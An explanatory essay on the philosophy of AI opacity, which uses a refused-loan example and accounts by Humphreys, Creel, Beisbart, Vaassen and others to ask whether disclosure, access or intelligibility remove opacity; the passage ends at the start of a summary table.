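# The opacity problem in AI and whether transparency solves it

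## What is the opacity problem, and why is transparency offered as the remedy?

The opacity problem is the difficulty of finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches its outputs. A system is opaque to someone who needs to know how it got from an input to an output, such as from a chest scan to a diagnosis, but cannot get that information or cannot understand it. Most technology is opaque to most of its users, but many AI systems are also opaque to specialists, including the engineers who built them. Opaque systems are often called "black boxes". Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term both when an observer does not know or cannot access a trained model's inner workings and when the observer can see them in full but cannot interpret them because they are too complex.

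Companies, governments and civil society groups most often propose transparency as the remedy. Mittelstadt counts it among the most common principles in AI ethics frameworks, and in 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission made it one of seven key requirements for AI. Andrada, Clowes and Smart note in *Varieties of Transparency* that the group did not define the word any further. This matters because people use "transparency" for measures that have little in common, and a measure that informs one person may not inform another.

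### Neural networks, weights and training

Early AI was less opaque because programmers wrote the rules. *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rolf Drechsler, gives a typical rule, that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back. Anyone could follow such a rule, but it soon failed because the real world is full of exceptions. As Walmsley (2020) describes this older approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, people supply rules and data, and the computer applies the rules to the data. In machine learning, people supply the data, and the computer forms its own rules from the patterns in them.

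A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many small calculating units, loosely named after nerve cells. The simplest network is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the total is over a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise.

In a toy version for a bank, the unit receives three facts about an applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: has a steady job, missed a payment in the past year, owns a home. The weights are 2, −3 and 1, and the unit approves any total above 1. An applicant with a job, a missed payment and a home scores 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and is refused. The same applicant without the missed payment scores 3 and gets the loan. With only three weights, anyone can read them as a rule in which a missed payment counts for more than a job.

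Training sets the weights. Software starts from arbitrary values, runs past cases through the network, compares each output with what really happened, and changes the weights to reduce the error. Suppose the bank's records show that a borrower with a job, a missed payment and a home repaid in full, but the toy unit would have refused the loan. The standard correction for a perceptron adds 1 to the weight of every fact that was present, which gives 3, −2 and 2. The borrower's total rises to 3, and the unit approves. But the new weights apply to every applicant. A homeowner with no job and no missed payments used to score 1 and be refused, but now scores 2 and is approved. This change is a by-product of correcting the error on a different borrower, and nobody at the bank decided that homeowners without jobs are good risks.

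Modern networks stack such units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. The largest networks contain billions of weights, and training repeats the small corrections over enormous numbers of examples. A number in a middle layer may not correspond to any item on the application form, or to anything with a name. The engineers could not have written out the rules in advance, because the technique's appeal, as Walmsley notes, is that it picks up patterns people were not aware of.

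A neural network can be opaque even when its arithmetic is visible. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that someone with the input and the weights could trace every unit's response, layer by layer, and so predict the output. Except in the smallest networks, that person would still not know why the network classified the input correctly or how much each unit contributed to the result.

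### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a neural network gave her application a low score, and three people want to know more.

The applicant does not know which facts about her counted, or how much. She cannot tell whether she was refused because of an error in her file, something she could fix within a year, or something she cannot change. She may not know that a computer produced the score.

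The bank's loan officer knows that much, and perhaps has a list of the inputs that weighed most. The officer cannot find out whether the bank would defend the model's grounds, or whether the score is reliable for a type of borrower who was rare in the training data. Often the bank did not build the model. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, gathered responses from 118 firms about their use of AI. Of those using AI or planning to, 46% said they had only "partial understanding" of the technologies they use, and 34% claimed "complete understanding". The partial understanding was mainly due to models bought from outside suppliers. The firms assessed themselves, so the figures reflect their confidence more than their comprehension. Of the firms already using AI, 81% employed some method of explaining its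 outputs, usually one that estimates how much each input contributed, so evidently many firms can have such a method and still report only partial understanding.

The engineer who trained the network has the weights, code and training data, and can rerun the application and get exactly the same score. But the engineer cannot tell whether the network in effect lowered the applicant's score for changing jobs, for the district she lives in, or for some combination of forty things that no one has ever thought of as a reason.

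The example simplifies lending practice. The most common type of model in the survey, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. But a sum over hundreds of trees is hardly easier for a refused applicant to follow than the model in the example, and she doesn't learn what produced her score just because a person signed the letter.

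### Three things called transparency

Someone who demands transparency from this bank might be asking it to disclose information about the system, such as its purpose, the kinds of data behind it, its test results and perhaps its code. Andrada and colleagues call this "information transparency". They observe that no fixed rule determines what an organisation must disclose to satisfy the demand, since a regulator and a customer need different information even when both are judging whether the system deserves trust. Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern a system, and uses "interpretability" for questions about how the model itself works.

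The demand might instead be for access, the ability to inspect a model's inner workings, especially its weights. Both the engineer and an outside auditor with a copy of the bank's model have access.

The demand might instead be for intelligibility. A system is intelligible to a person if that person can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Intelligibility therefore depends on the person, and an explanation that satisfies the engineer may be useless to the applicant.

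A bank can provide any of these without the others. If it posted its network's weights on a public website, everyone would have access and the refusal would be no more intelligible than before. If it scored applicants with a six-line points table and kept the table in a safe, the system would be perfectly intelligible to anyone who saw it, and no customer would have access. It could also publish forty pages on its data and testing while showing nobody the model. Walmsley draws a similar line between "outward" transparency, which concerns a system's relation to its developers, users and the media, and "functional" transparency about its inner workings. Organisations can often achieve the outward kind without much trouble, Walmsley argues, while the functional kind is in many cases much harder to attain. (Some philosophers of technology use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a tool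 so well adapted to its user that it drops out of attention, as a good pair of glasses does. That sense plays no part in the debate about opacity.)

Intelligibility is close to understanding, which differs from having information. To understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, well enough to answer what-if questions about it. Someone can memorize a bus timetable and still have no idea what will happen if the bridge closes. Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives an example close to the loan case. A rejected applicant asks for the reason and learns that the application activated node 64879508, which activated one further node and inhibited another, and that this pattern yields a negative outcome. The explanation is true and names causes, but it doesn't help the applicant, who has no idea what those nodes do. Creel makes the more general point that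 the information that is enough for a machine to classify something can differ so much, in kind and in scale, from what people treat as reasons that it explains little to them.

People can also have a useful understanding of something without having most of the information about it. In Vaassen's example, a listener can know that turning a volume control changes the loudness in proportion, and use that to answer many practical questions, without knowing anything about the circuit in between.

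### The remedy as an argument

The reasoning that leads from opacity to transparency usually goes unstated. Spelled out, it has four steps.

1. Opacity is a lack of information about a system's workings.
2. Transparency supplies that information.
3. Whoever has the information understands the system.
4. Whoever understands the system can check its outputs, decide whether to trust them, and contest them.

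If all four are true, transparency gives the applicant, the loan officer and the engineer what they were missing. The argument holds up fairly well for rules that people write by hand. Walmsley quotes the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argues that such automation is opaque only when the institution behind it does not want people to know how it makes its decisions. If the bank uses the points table in the safe, opening the safe solves the problem. But there are exceptions. Creel discusses climate models that have grown through decades of makeshift repairs until no one can say how the whole program works, even though every line can be read.

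With trained networks, each step from disclosure to information, from information to understanding, and from understanding to contesting a decision becomes doubtful. What an organisation releases may be incomplete, or may describe its procedures and leave out the model. The engineer already has the information and still finds the system opaque, which counts against treating opacity as missing information (philosophers disagree about what is missing). Vaassen's explanation in terms of nodes likewise provides information without understanding. An applicant might understand why the bank refused her and still have no one to appeal to. Contesting a decision may not require understanding it either, since Walmsley proposes contestability, the means to challenge an output, as a fallback for cases where no one can understand how the system produced it.

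Part of the argument's appeal comes from a shift in what "transparency" means. In the first two steps it has to mean disclosure or access, because a bank can provide those. The step from there to understanding requires that the system be intelligible to the person who receives the information. If transparency is defined as intelligibility, understanding follows at once, but the claim that transparency is available becomes much harder to support, because a bank can't make a system intelligible just by releasing a file.

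The reasons for wanting transparency are still good. Those Mittelstadt lists include auditing a system, complying with the law, finding and repairing faults, detecting bias, and helping staff to work with the system. Mittelstadt also warns that applicants may game a system whose criteria they know, that trade secrets may be lost, and that false explanations could be used to exploit people's trust. Knowing how a model works may also be unnecessary where errors do little harm or where people want only predictive performance. The two most developed arguments for transparency come from science and from the position of people like the loan applicant.

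### Explanation and error in science

Creel's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and in particular its Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS) detector, which registers far more collisions than anyone could store. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that the detector's first stage of filtering receives 40 million events a second and keeps about 100,000 of them. The electronics have 3.8 microseconds to sort each event.

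When Creel wrote, CMS physicists were considering deep neural networks for such work, a prospect that had alarmed some of their colleagues for years. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Called In to Tackle LHC Data Deluge* reported in December 2015 that many physicists disliked the idea of discarding data that might contain a great discovery, using criteria that an algorithm had arrived at and nobody could inspect. "It's a nightmare for them," said Cécile Germain, a computer scientist who worked with them.

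Creel draws two reasons for transparency from cases like this, one of which is scientific explanation. On some leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the mechanism behind it, which requires identifying the mechanism's parts and the causal relations among them. Someone who sees only a black box's inputs and outputs can identify neither. A network might sort collisions very well without helping physicists understand what made the interesting ones interesting.

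The other reason is to detect what Creel calls artifacts, which are results or behaviour caused by a fault in how the computation runs and which its designers neither expected nor wanted. Scientists can often verify a large computation only with more computation, so seeing the process helps them check the result. Google researchers, for instance, made a network generate images of what it was matching when it labelled a picture "dumbbell". The images showed dumbbells with parts of arms attached. The researchers suspected that the network's training images had never shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. A long run of correct labels would have concealed this defect.

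Another of Creel's examples fits the argument less well. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, and the outputs disagreed, which exposed coding errors their field had not known about. The cosmologists then had to examine the code in detail to bring the two packages into agreement. Transparency helps researchers find artifacts, but they can sometimes detect that something is wrong without it, by comparing the outputs of independent systems.

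Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that CMS has since begun running two machine-learning filters in the first stage. They look for collisions that differ from the rest, without relying on a theory of what a new particle would look like. In 2024 they selected more than four billion events. Known particles, including the Z boson, stand out clearly in the data they keep, which is evidence that they select sensibly. This check on outputs works well for known physics, but it cannot show which unfamiliar events the filters miss, and nobody can recover an event once the first stage has rejected it. The physicists have limited this risk by adding the filters to the conventional selection criteria, and events that only the filters catch make up less than one percent of what the first stage lets through.

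Vami also describes a test that supports Creel's point about explanation. The physicists used a classifier to search stored data for anomalous jets (sprays of particles from a collision) without specifying what to look for, and it isolated a group of them. To find out what they were, the team scrambled one input at a time and measured how much the anomaly score changed. Three inputs mattered most. In the most anomalous events, these indicated a jet with a mass of about 173 billion electronvolts, three prongs and a bottom quark inside, which is the signature of the top quark. Without that step, the team would have had a group of unusual events and no explanation of them. The top quark was already known, and the researchers had chosen it for the test so that they could recognise the answer.

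### Explanations for the people affected

Vaassen argues that a loan applicant has a claim to transparency even though she is not trying to explain nature or debug software, and that she would have this claim even if the bank's model were accurate and free of bias.

Vaassen defines an AI system as transparent to a person to the extent that the person is "in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes", and opaque to the extent that the person is not. The definition uses an interventionist account of causal explanation, on which one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, would change the second or its probability. If better references would have raised a candidate's chance of getting a job, then weak references help to explain the rejection. A person grasps the explanation when they know what the causes were and how the outcome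 varies with them. Transparency in this sense is a matter of degree and relative to a person. It also applies to future decisions, so someone thinking of applying for a loan next year can ask which factors would count.

Vaassen then imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. Vaassen stipulates that no team of people or other program would choose better. Rejected candidates can have their applications considered by a non-AI system, the government answers for mistakes, and the public trusts GOV-1. Yet nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government career cannot tell whether to work for higher grades or go on an exchange programme, or whether it was foolish to leave the student union for an extra course in mathematics. She also cannot weigh the career against other uses of her time, because she does not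 know what she would have to give up for it. People direct their lives by working out what leads to what and acting on it. When they cannot know what leads to a life-changing decision, they lose that ability and, Vaassen adds, some of their responsibility for how things turn out.

The same applies to the refused loan. Even if the score was right and the woman would have defaulted, it would still help her to know that two years in one job would have changed the result, because she could then decide whether the loan is worth staying in a job that long.

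Critics object that demands for transparency hold machines to a standard no human meets. Vaassen cites Zerilli and colleagues, who point out that we accept the decisions of judges and committees without knowing how their brains work, and London, who makes a similar point about medical treatments whose mechanisms doctors do not fully understand. The autonomy argument largely avoids this objection, because it requires the kind of explanation a decent hiring committee already gives, such as that the references were unconvincing or the applicant had too little experience, and it counts against an inscrutable committee as much as an inscrutable program.

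This argument for transparency also requires less than many people suppose. The applicant needs to know which changes in her circumstances would reliably change the outcome, and Vaassen argues that this can be learned without opening the model, by varying the inputs and recording the outputs. So one of the strongest reasons for wanting transparency supports a modest, practical kind of intelligibility, not access to the weights or disclosure in bulk. Even that is hard to provide. A summary of a model's behaviour omits details that may have decided the case. What counts as a small change also differs from person to person, since moving house is easy for some applicants and out of the question for others. For Vaassen, whether the available methods give the right explanations reliably enough is an open empirical question, to be settled case by case.

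### The state of the question

In October 2026 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published its first entry on the subject, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Beisbart (2026) writes that computing specialists still find it hard to say why a particular input leads an AI system to a particular output, and why some models do so well on new data. The entry also shows why people rely on AI despite its opacity. AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning model, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions agree closely with the data. Given that record, Beisbart thinks we are justified in believing that the next prediction will be true or very nearly true. The record does not settle whether the model also gives anyone an understanding of protein folding.

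Beisbart describes the epistemology of AI as a field that has yet to establish itself, and divides the problem of opacity into five questions: what opacity and its opposites are, where opacity comes from, what interpretability is good for, how people might increase it, and how much of it they should expect. Philosophers have settled none of them. Beisbart and Räz (2022) had already argued in *Philosophy of science at sea* that computer science alone could not settle them, because the answers depend on what explanation and understanding are, which philosophers of science were debating long before neural networks existed.

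## What does opacity consist of?

The bank's engineer can inspect the whole network and still cannot say why it gave the applicant a low score. Philosophers disagree about what the engineer lacks. They took up the question largely because of computer simulations, which are programs that calculate how something such as the climate changes over time. Many accounts of opacity in AI extend, repair or reject a definition that Paul Humphreys proposed for simulations. The choice of account affects the remedy. Someone might be able to supply a missing fact, but more information may not help if the engineer lacks an ability or is asking for something that no one could learn from the network.

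### Missing knowledge

Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". What makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. In a simulation, the relevant elements are the computations that lead from the model to the output. In a mathematical proof, a step may matter to one reader and be too trivial to count for another. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* treats opacity as part of the "anthropocentric predicament", in which people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys was replying to two critics who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Philosophers had nearly always studied what human beings can know, and Humphreys argued that simulations push people away from the centre of the pursuit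 of knowledge.

Humphreys adds a stronger grade, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know in full. Large simulations are the usual example. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe the software that simulates collisions for ATLAS, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider. A full simulation can depend on about a million lines of code, which may translate into a hundred million processor instructions, and no one will ever review them all.

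The obvious cure for this sort of opacity is to learn the missing elements. Humphreys also mentions that the opacity would disappear if someone found a formula that solved a simulation's equations directly, because scientists would no longer depend on the long computation.

Boge and Grünke ask whether a more capable being could do better than we can. They borrow the demon that Laplace imagined in 1814, an intelligence so vast that nothing would be uncertain to it. Because the demon could work through any program, they classify even essential opacity as contingent, meaning that it depends on the agent. They reserve the name "fundamental opacity" for a process that no agent of any nature could know in full. We can simplify their definitions by leaving out a term for the agent's nature. Let R mean that a piece of information *i* is relevant to agent X at time *t*, and let K mean that X knows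 *i* at *t*.

- Opaque to X at *t*: ∃*i* (R ∧ ¬K). X is missing some relevant piece of information at that time.
- Essentially opaque to X: ∀*t* ∃*i* (R ∧ ¬K). At every time, X is missing some relevant piece.
- Fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀*t* ∃*i* (R ∧ ¬K). At every time, every agent is missing some relevant piece.

Fundamental opacity, so defined, requires only that each agent always misses something. Different agents may miss different things, so there need not be any one fact that nobody can know. Boge and Grünke are unsure whether any clear case exists. Their candidate comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment could determine. Simulations and neural networks are not fundamentally opaque, because the demon could follow every operation.

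Boge and Grünke's formulas count too many things as opaque. They replace "cannot know" with "never knows", on the ground that whatever is impossible never happens, but many possible things never happen either. If the bank kept its six-line points table in the safe for ever, no customer would ever know it, so the formulas would class it as essentially opaque to customers, although a child could read it. Boge's later *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* avoids this by stating both grades in terms of what people cannot know.

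A more serious objection, from Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021), is that a computation can be divided into "elements" of any size. If the elements are large, there are few of them and scientists may well know what each one yields, so the process is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The bank's network has the same problem. The engineer knows the one large element, that this file produced this score, and has no particular need to know the result of any single multiplication.

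An example in Humphreys's own paper counts against the definition. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would give us a mountain of tape in which we could not recognise turbulence or temperature. Humphreys uses the remark to argue that simulations need new, higher-level descriptions. But someone with all the tape would have every element and still be unable to recognise these properties, which suggests that opacity is more than a lack of elements.

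### Steps that no one can check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make Humphreys's definition more exact. They treat a computation as a justification with premises, steps and a conclusion, like an argument. The relevant elements are the steps. To know them, a person must have access to them and be able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. A person may lack access because the computer produces and discards steps too fast for anyone to record, or may have a complete record that nobody could finish checking.

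Their example of a process that is not opaque is a program that displays "hello world" on a screen. Someone who knows the processor's circuits and writes the program in machine code can justify every step. Once they understand how a half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits) works, they can treat its result as a single step. The only difference with longer programs is that the justification would take too long. Philosophers of mathematics had already encountered this problem in the proof that four colours are enough for any map. Beisbart recounts that the proof relied on a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations have a certain property, which no person could do by hand in a reasonable time.

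Durán and Formanek also ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. Checking a trillion steps is not logically impossible for a human, so they settle on a common-sense reading, in which people have limited time, space and mental capacity. Their final definition is less carefully worded, and calls a process opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. If we take "and" literally, the process is not opaque to the engineer with a complete printout. But their discussion shows that they treat either lack of access or inability to survey the steps as enough for opacity.

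On this account, checking the whole computation by hand would remove the opacity. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, thinks that good engineering would make such a check unnecessary, because programmers can correct a well-designed program one module at a time. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer from people who work on another, so that nobody has to think about everything at once. Durán and Formanek do not expect people to be able to follow large computations in full, but they argue that people can be justified in believing the results if there is evidence that the process is reliable.

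Beisbart objects that this kind of opacity is a familiar engineering problem. Modellers call it verification, which means showing that a program solves its equations correctly. They cannot do this by hand, so they test programs on problems with known solutions. Beisbart also notes that the steps of a simulation justify its output only if the model is assumed to be right. This limitation is severe for the bank, because even if clerks rechecked all of the network's arithmetic, the bank would learn for certain only that the network gives this application a low score, not whether the applicant is a bad risk or which facts about her lowered the score.

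### Difficulty in understanding

Beisbart's main argument is a thought experiment about a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, without grasping that the earlier value is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. She has all the knowledge that Humphreys, Durán and Formanek require, but the simulation is still opaque to her in the ordinary sense.

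Beisbart defines opacity as a disposition to resist being known and understood. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up and applied it find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Opacity in this sense comes in degrees, and people can reduce it.

HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, predicted in one application that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One can explain this figure by the electrical events in the computer, by the computations, or by the modelled climate. The first two explanations are far too long for anyone to know. The third is manageable. The modelled oceans and atmosphere started in a certain state, the model's equations governed how they changed, and the program solved the equations well enough. So scientists can know why the model gave 0.44 metres. But to understand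 why, they must also be able to answer what-if questions, a condition Beisbart takes from the philosopher Alison Hills. They would have to be able to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would give 0.32 metres instead. Being able to make these inferences would remove the opacity, but they are extremely hard.

Beisbart gives several reasons why running the model again with different clouds is of limited help, mainly that it takes too long. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one type of processor to simulate a single month, and at that rate simulating 400 years would take more than two years. Repeated runs also tend to teach a scientist to make only rough predictions, so she can tell that rainfall will increase but not by how much.

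These answers are weaker for the bank's network, because it can score any altered application almost instantly and return an exact number. But the engineer cannot see the overall pattern this way, because an application with forty yes-or-no entries has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, about a trillion. Beisbart asks whether someone who has to consult the machine for every answer thereby understands it. He leaves the question open, since it depends on whether we count a person together with a computer as the one who understands. The question matters much more for trained networks than for climate models.

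Using average scientists as the standard keeps opacity from depending on who is looking, but it doesn't directly cover the loan applicant. Beisbart remarks only that whatever is difficult for scientists will be difficult for laypeople too.

### Levels of a computer system

Anyone who wants to reduce opacity has to know which part of the system to look at. Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency, each with a corresponding form of opacity.

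Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. It can be missing when no person designed the algorithm. In genetic programming, for example, software assembles many small programs from fragments, tests them on a task, swaps parts among the most successful, makes random changes and repeats the process. The winning program may be so long and unintuitive that people cannot say which algorithm it is, only what general class it belongs to.

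Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A programmer can lack it while knowing exactly what the program is for. Creel's example is a ready-made Python function for integration. The function may accept a type of data the programmer did not have in mind and return a number without performing the expected calculation. The programmer will not easily find the error by tracing their own code, because it comes from a mismatch between their expectations and code that somebody else wrote.

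Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Run transparency also includes knowledge of faults in the data. Some courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, based partly on the number of earlier arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same crimes, the scores reflect that bias, and detecting it requires knowing how the data were collected.

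Creel argues that a person can have any of these forms of transparency without the others, and criticises Humphreys for supposing that a program broken down into intelligible steps would also reveal its algorithm. A statement of the algorithm, a map of the code's parts and their relations, and records of the run each provide a different form. Since full transparency is often unattainable, Creel recommends seeking whichever form serves the purpose. A physicist who suspects a faulty detector, for example, needs run transparency but doesn't need to know the algorithm.

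The scheme fits trained networks less well than hand-written programs. As Creel acknowledges, machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the training algorithm and the one it produces. The bank's engineer knows the first but not the second, so the training is functionally transparent but the algorithm that matters to the applicant is opaque.

### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person, and several later writers have developed this idea. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity by their sources. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* lists these sources as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which people apply them. The third arises because machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions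 at once, and humans do not reason that way.

In the loan case, secrecy keeps the applicant from learning what the bank knows. The loan officer could read the bank's technical report but might not follow it. The engineer has the report and the training, and still runs into the mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning. The cures differ accordingly. The bank could end its secrecy tomorrow, and a course in statistics would help the officer, but neither would do anything for the engineer. (Others look for the source in the networks themselves: Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, traces each of two kinds of opacity to a single property, while Boge and Grünke separate the effects of complexity from those of the learning method.)

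*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) begins with a similar case, in which a bank rejects a credit card application without further justification. If the bank could find out the reasons but does not share them, the opacity is "shallow". It is a matter of power, and the bank can remove it by telling the customer. If even the bank's own analysts cannot find out the reasons, the system has "standard" or black-box opacity, which Müller attributes to machine learning in particular. The customer may be unable to tell which kind she faces, because the bank would tell her "the system has decided" in either case.

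Müller traces the opacity problem to the human practice of justifying decisions. When a rejected loan applicant asks why, she wants reasons, and a list of causes would not satisfy her. This explains why people worry about opacity in lending but not in thermostats. However, it also sets a standard that a full causal account of the network might not meet.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, favours the view that opacity belongs to the situation of a person dealing with a system rather than to the system itself. On this view, even essential opacity means only that a particular person has no realistic way past the limits they face. Greif arranges earlier accounts by how narrowly they specify the agent to whom a system is opaque. Humphreys allows for any thinking agent, including machines; Beisbart considers human beings; and Carlos Zednik (2021), among others, considers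 particular stakeholders with their own knowledge and intentions. These stakeholders also want to know different things. Beisbart and Räz cite Zednik for the idea that understanding a model means being able to answer several types of question, not only requests for an explanation. On a view of this kind, a system may be opaque to an applicant and transparent to an auditor, and the remedy is to answer each person's own question.

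Beisbart objects that if a person's interests determine which elements are relevant, a process stops being opaque to anyone who stops caring about it. Defenders can answer that a person's position determines what they need to know. A loan officer who has lost interest in the model still needs to know whether it is reliable for the borrower. Alvarado (2021) also objects, in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, that the limitations of an agent do not explain every instance of opacity. Alvarado calls the exceptions "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent". If they exist, improving people's skills would not remove them, and conventional accounts leave out part of what makes computational methods opaque.

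### Questions that the workings cannot answer

Facchini and Termine think that most researchers in explainable AI judge opacity by the needs of computer scientists. These researchers commonly treat decision trees, rule-based systems and linear models as inherently transparent, and neural networks as inherently opaque. Facchini and Termine give two cases that do not fit. The first is a molecular biologist who wants to understand how mutations in the genome cause a disease. A decision tree that predicts the disease from a few mutations might be easy to read, but it would be as opaque to the biologist as a neural network, because neither explains the mechanism. The second is the study of human vision, where scientists regard neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because networks can show how something built roughly like a brain could carry out the processes involved in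 seeing.

Their taxonomy has three categories. "Access opacity" concerns the system itself, and occurs when people have limited access to the elements that explain its behaviour. They define access to an element as knowing where it is and what role it plays, which is more than being able to inspect it. The engineer can look up any weight in the bank's network but has access to almost none in this sense. Access opacity can affect the training data and procedure as well as the finished model. When a system learns from the open web, for example, nobody can reconstruct afterwards which data influenced it.

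"Link opacity" occurs when scientists use a model to study a phenomenon but learn too little from it about the phenomenon's causes, mechanisms or laws. It resembles what other philosophers call link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. The last type is "semantic opacity", which Greif calls "informational opacity" and describes as an issue with the format in which a system stores and manipulates information.

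Access opacity can come from secrecy, a person's lack of background knowledge, or the system's complexity, so it has several remedies. Reducing link opacity requires causal knowledge, which usually comes from experiments on cells rather than a closer look at the model. This is a reason to doubt that link opacity is opacity at all. A barometer helps predict storms without showing what causes them, yet no one calls it opaque. Beisbart and Räz use the word in the more usual way when they observe that people can understand how a small decision tree makes its predictions.

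Müller's "deep opacity" concerns what people could one day extract from a set of data, so it also lies outside the model's workings. Suppose the bank asks its customers to let it share their records in anonymous form. Analysts can establish what a given method reveals about those records today, but not what later methods will reveal or what the records would reveal in combination with other data. Müller notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways to identify people in databases that had seemed safe to publish. The customers cannot give informed consent because nobody can tell them what their records might reveal.

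No explanation of the bank's network would help with this, and publishing the data would make it worse. The remedies Müller describes reduce what the data contain. In one, a coin toss decides whether each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully or at random. If 30% of customers have missed a payment, about 40% will answer yes, with 15% doing so truthfully and 25% at random. A statistician who knows the procedure can double the 40% and subtract 50 percentage points to recover the true figure, but no individual answer shows whether that person has missed a payment.

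Deep opacity makes privacy harder to protect, but it has little to do with how a system reaches its outputs. It would arise just as much for a bank that used the six-line points table and kept good records.

### Rules that no one can state

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024, in English 2026), Demichelis looks for the root of the problem in language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, or a rabbit in that particular position, and the pointing does not settle which. Demichelis argues that a neural network in training is in the linguist's position. People show it labelled pictures, and if every wolf in them stands in snow, the network may attach the label "wolf" to the snow.

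The rest of the argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People learn what words mean by using them in shared activities, which Wittgenstein called language games, rather than from rules. Rules alone would not be enough, because a person must still know how to apply a rule, and a second rule for applying the first would raise the same difficulty. Engineers turned to neural networks because they could not write down rules for telling cats from dogs, and Demichelis concludes that it makes no sense to look for such rules inside the network afterwards. On this view, opacity has no cure, and people should give up "explainability", meaning an account free of all ambiguity, and settle for "interpretability", meaning partial readings that they work out together with those who use the system or are subject to it.

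The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A trained network does follow an exact rule, since its weights fix the output for every input. People lack a version of the rule that is short enough to grasp and uses concepts they have, which is close to the mismatch Burrell described. The ambiguity about wolves is also easier to resolve than Quine's story suggests, because a tester can show the network a wolf on grass and a husky in snow and see which one it labels a wolf. Other ambiguities will remain, but the test settles one that mattered. Finally, if nobody can state the rules for using words, the limit applies to loan officers as much as to networks. Demichelis accepts this and calls our own use of language a black box. But then the limit cannot explain why a refused applicant usually gets a more useful answer from a person who made the decision than from a network.

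### Words and substance

Several of these disagreements are about words, not facts. Boge and Grünke call neural networks "algorithmically transparent", while Creel says that we do not know the algorithm a trained network carries out. Boge and Grünke mean the operations that programmers specified, while Creel means the rule that the network learned in training. Similarly, people who disagree about whether the biologist's decision tree is opaque can agree that it is easy to read but does not explain the disease.

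The dispute between Humphreys and Beisbart is partly about how to use the word "opacity". In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) compares the dispute to one over a medical diagnosis. Scientists report symptoms, such as being unable to predict a model's behavior accurately, and Beisbart argues that Humphreys identified only one of several causes. Another cause is that researchers do not yet have informative higher-level descriptions of their models. Whether we use "opacity" for all the symptoms or only for one especially important cause is then just a matter of convenience.

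The claim about causes, however, is substantive, and evidence bears on it. If people found networks opaque only because there are too many steps to check, a network small enough to check would not be opaque. Boge observes that even in rather small networks that people could in principle inspect, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute or how the whole network arrives at its prediction. That supports Beisbart, and it means that a faster or more patient checker would not solve the engineer's problem. Greif and Alvarado also disagree about something substantive when Greif holds, and Alvarado denies, that all opacity depends on the person, because better explanations or education can overcome only opacity that does. Newman's dispute with Durán and Formanek is substantive too, because it is about what good engineering can achieve.

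The table below shows whether, for a large trained network like the bank's, disclosure or access would remove opacity as each account defines it.

| Account | What is missing | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
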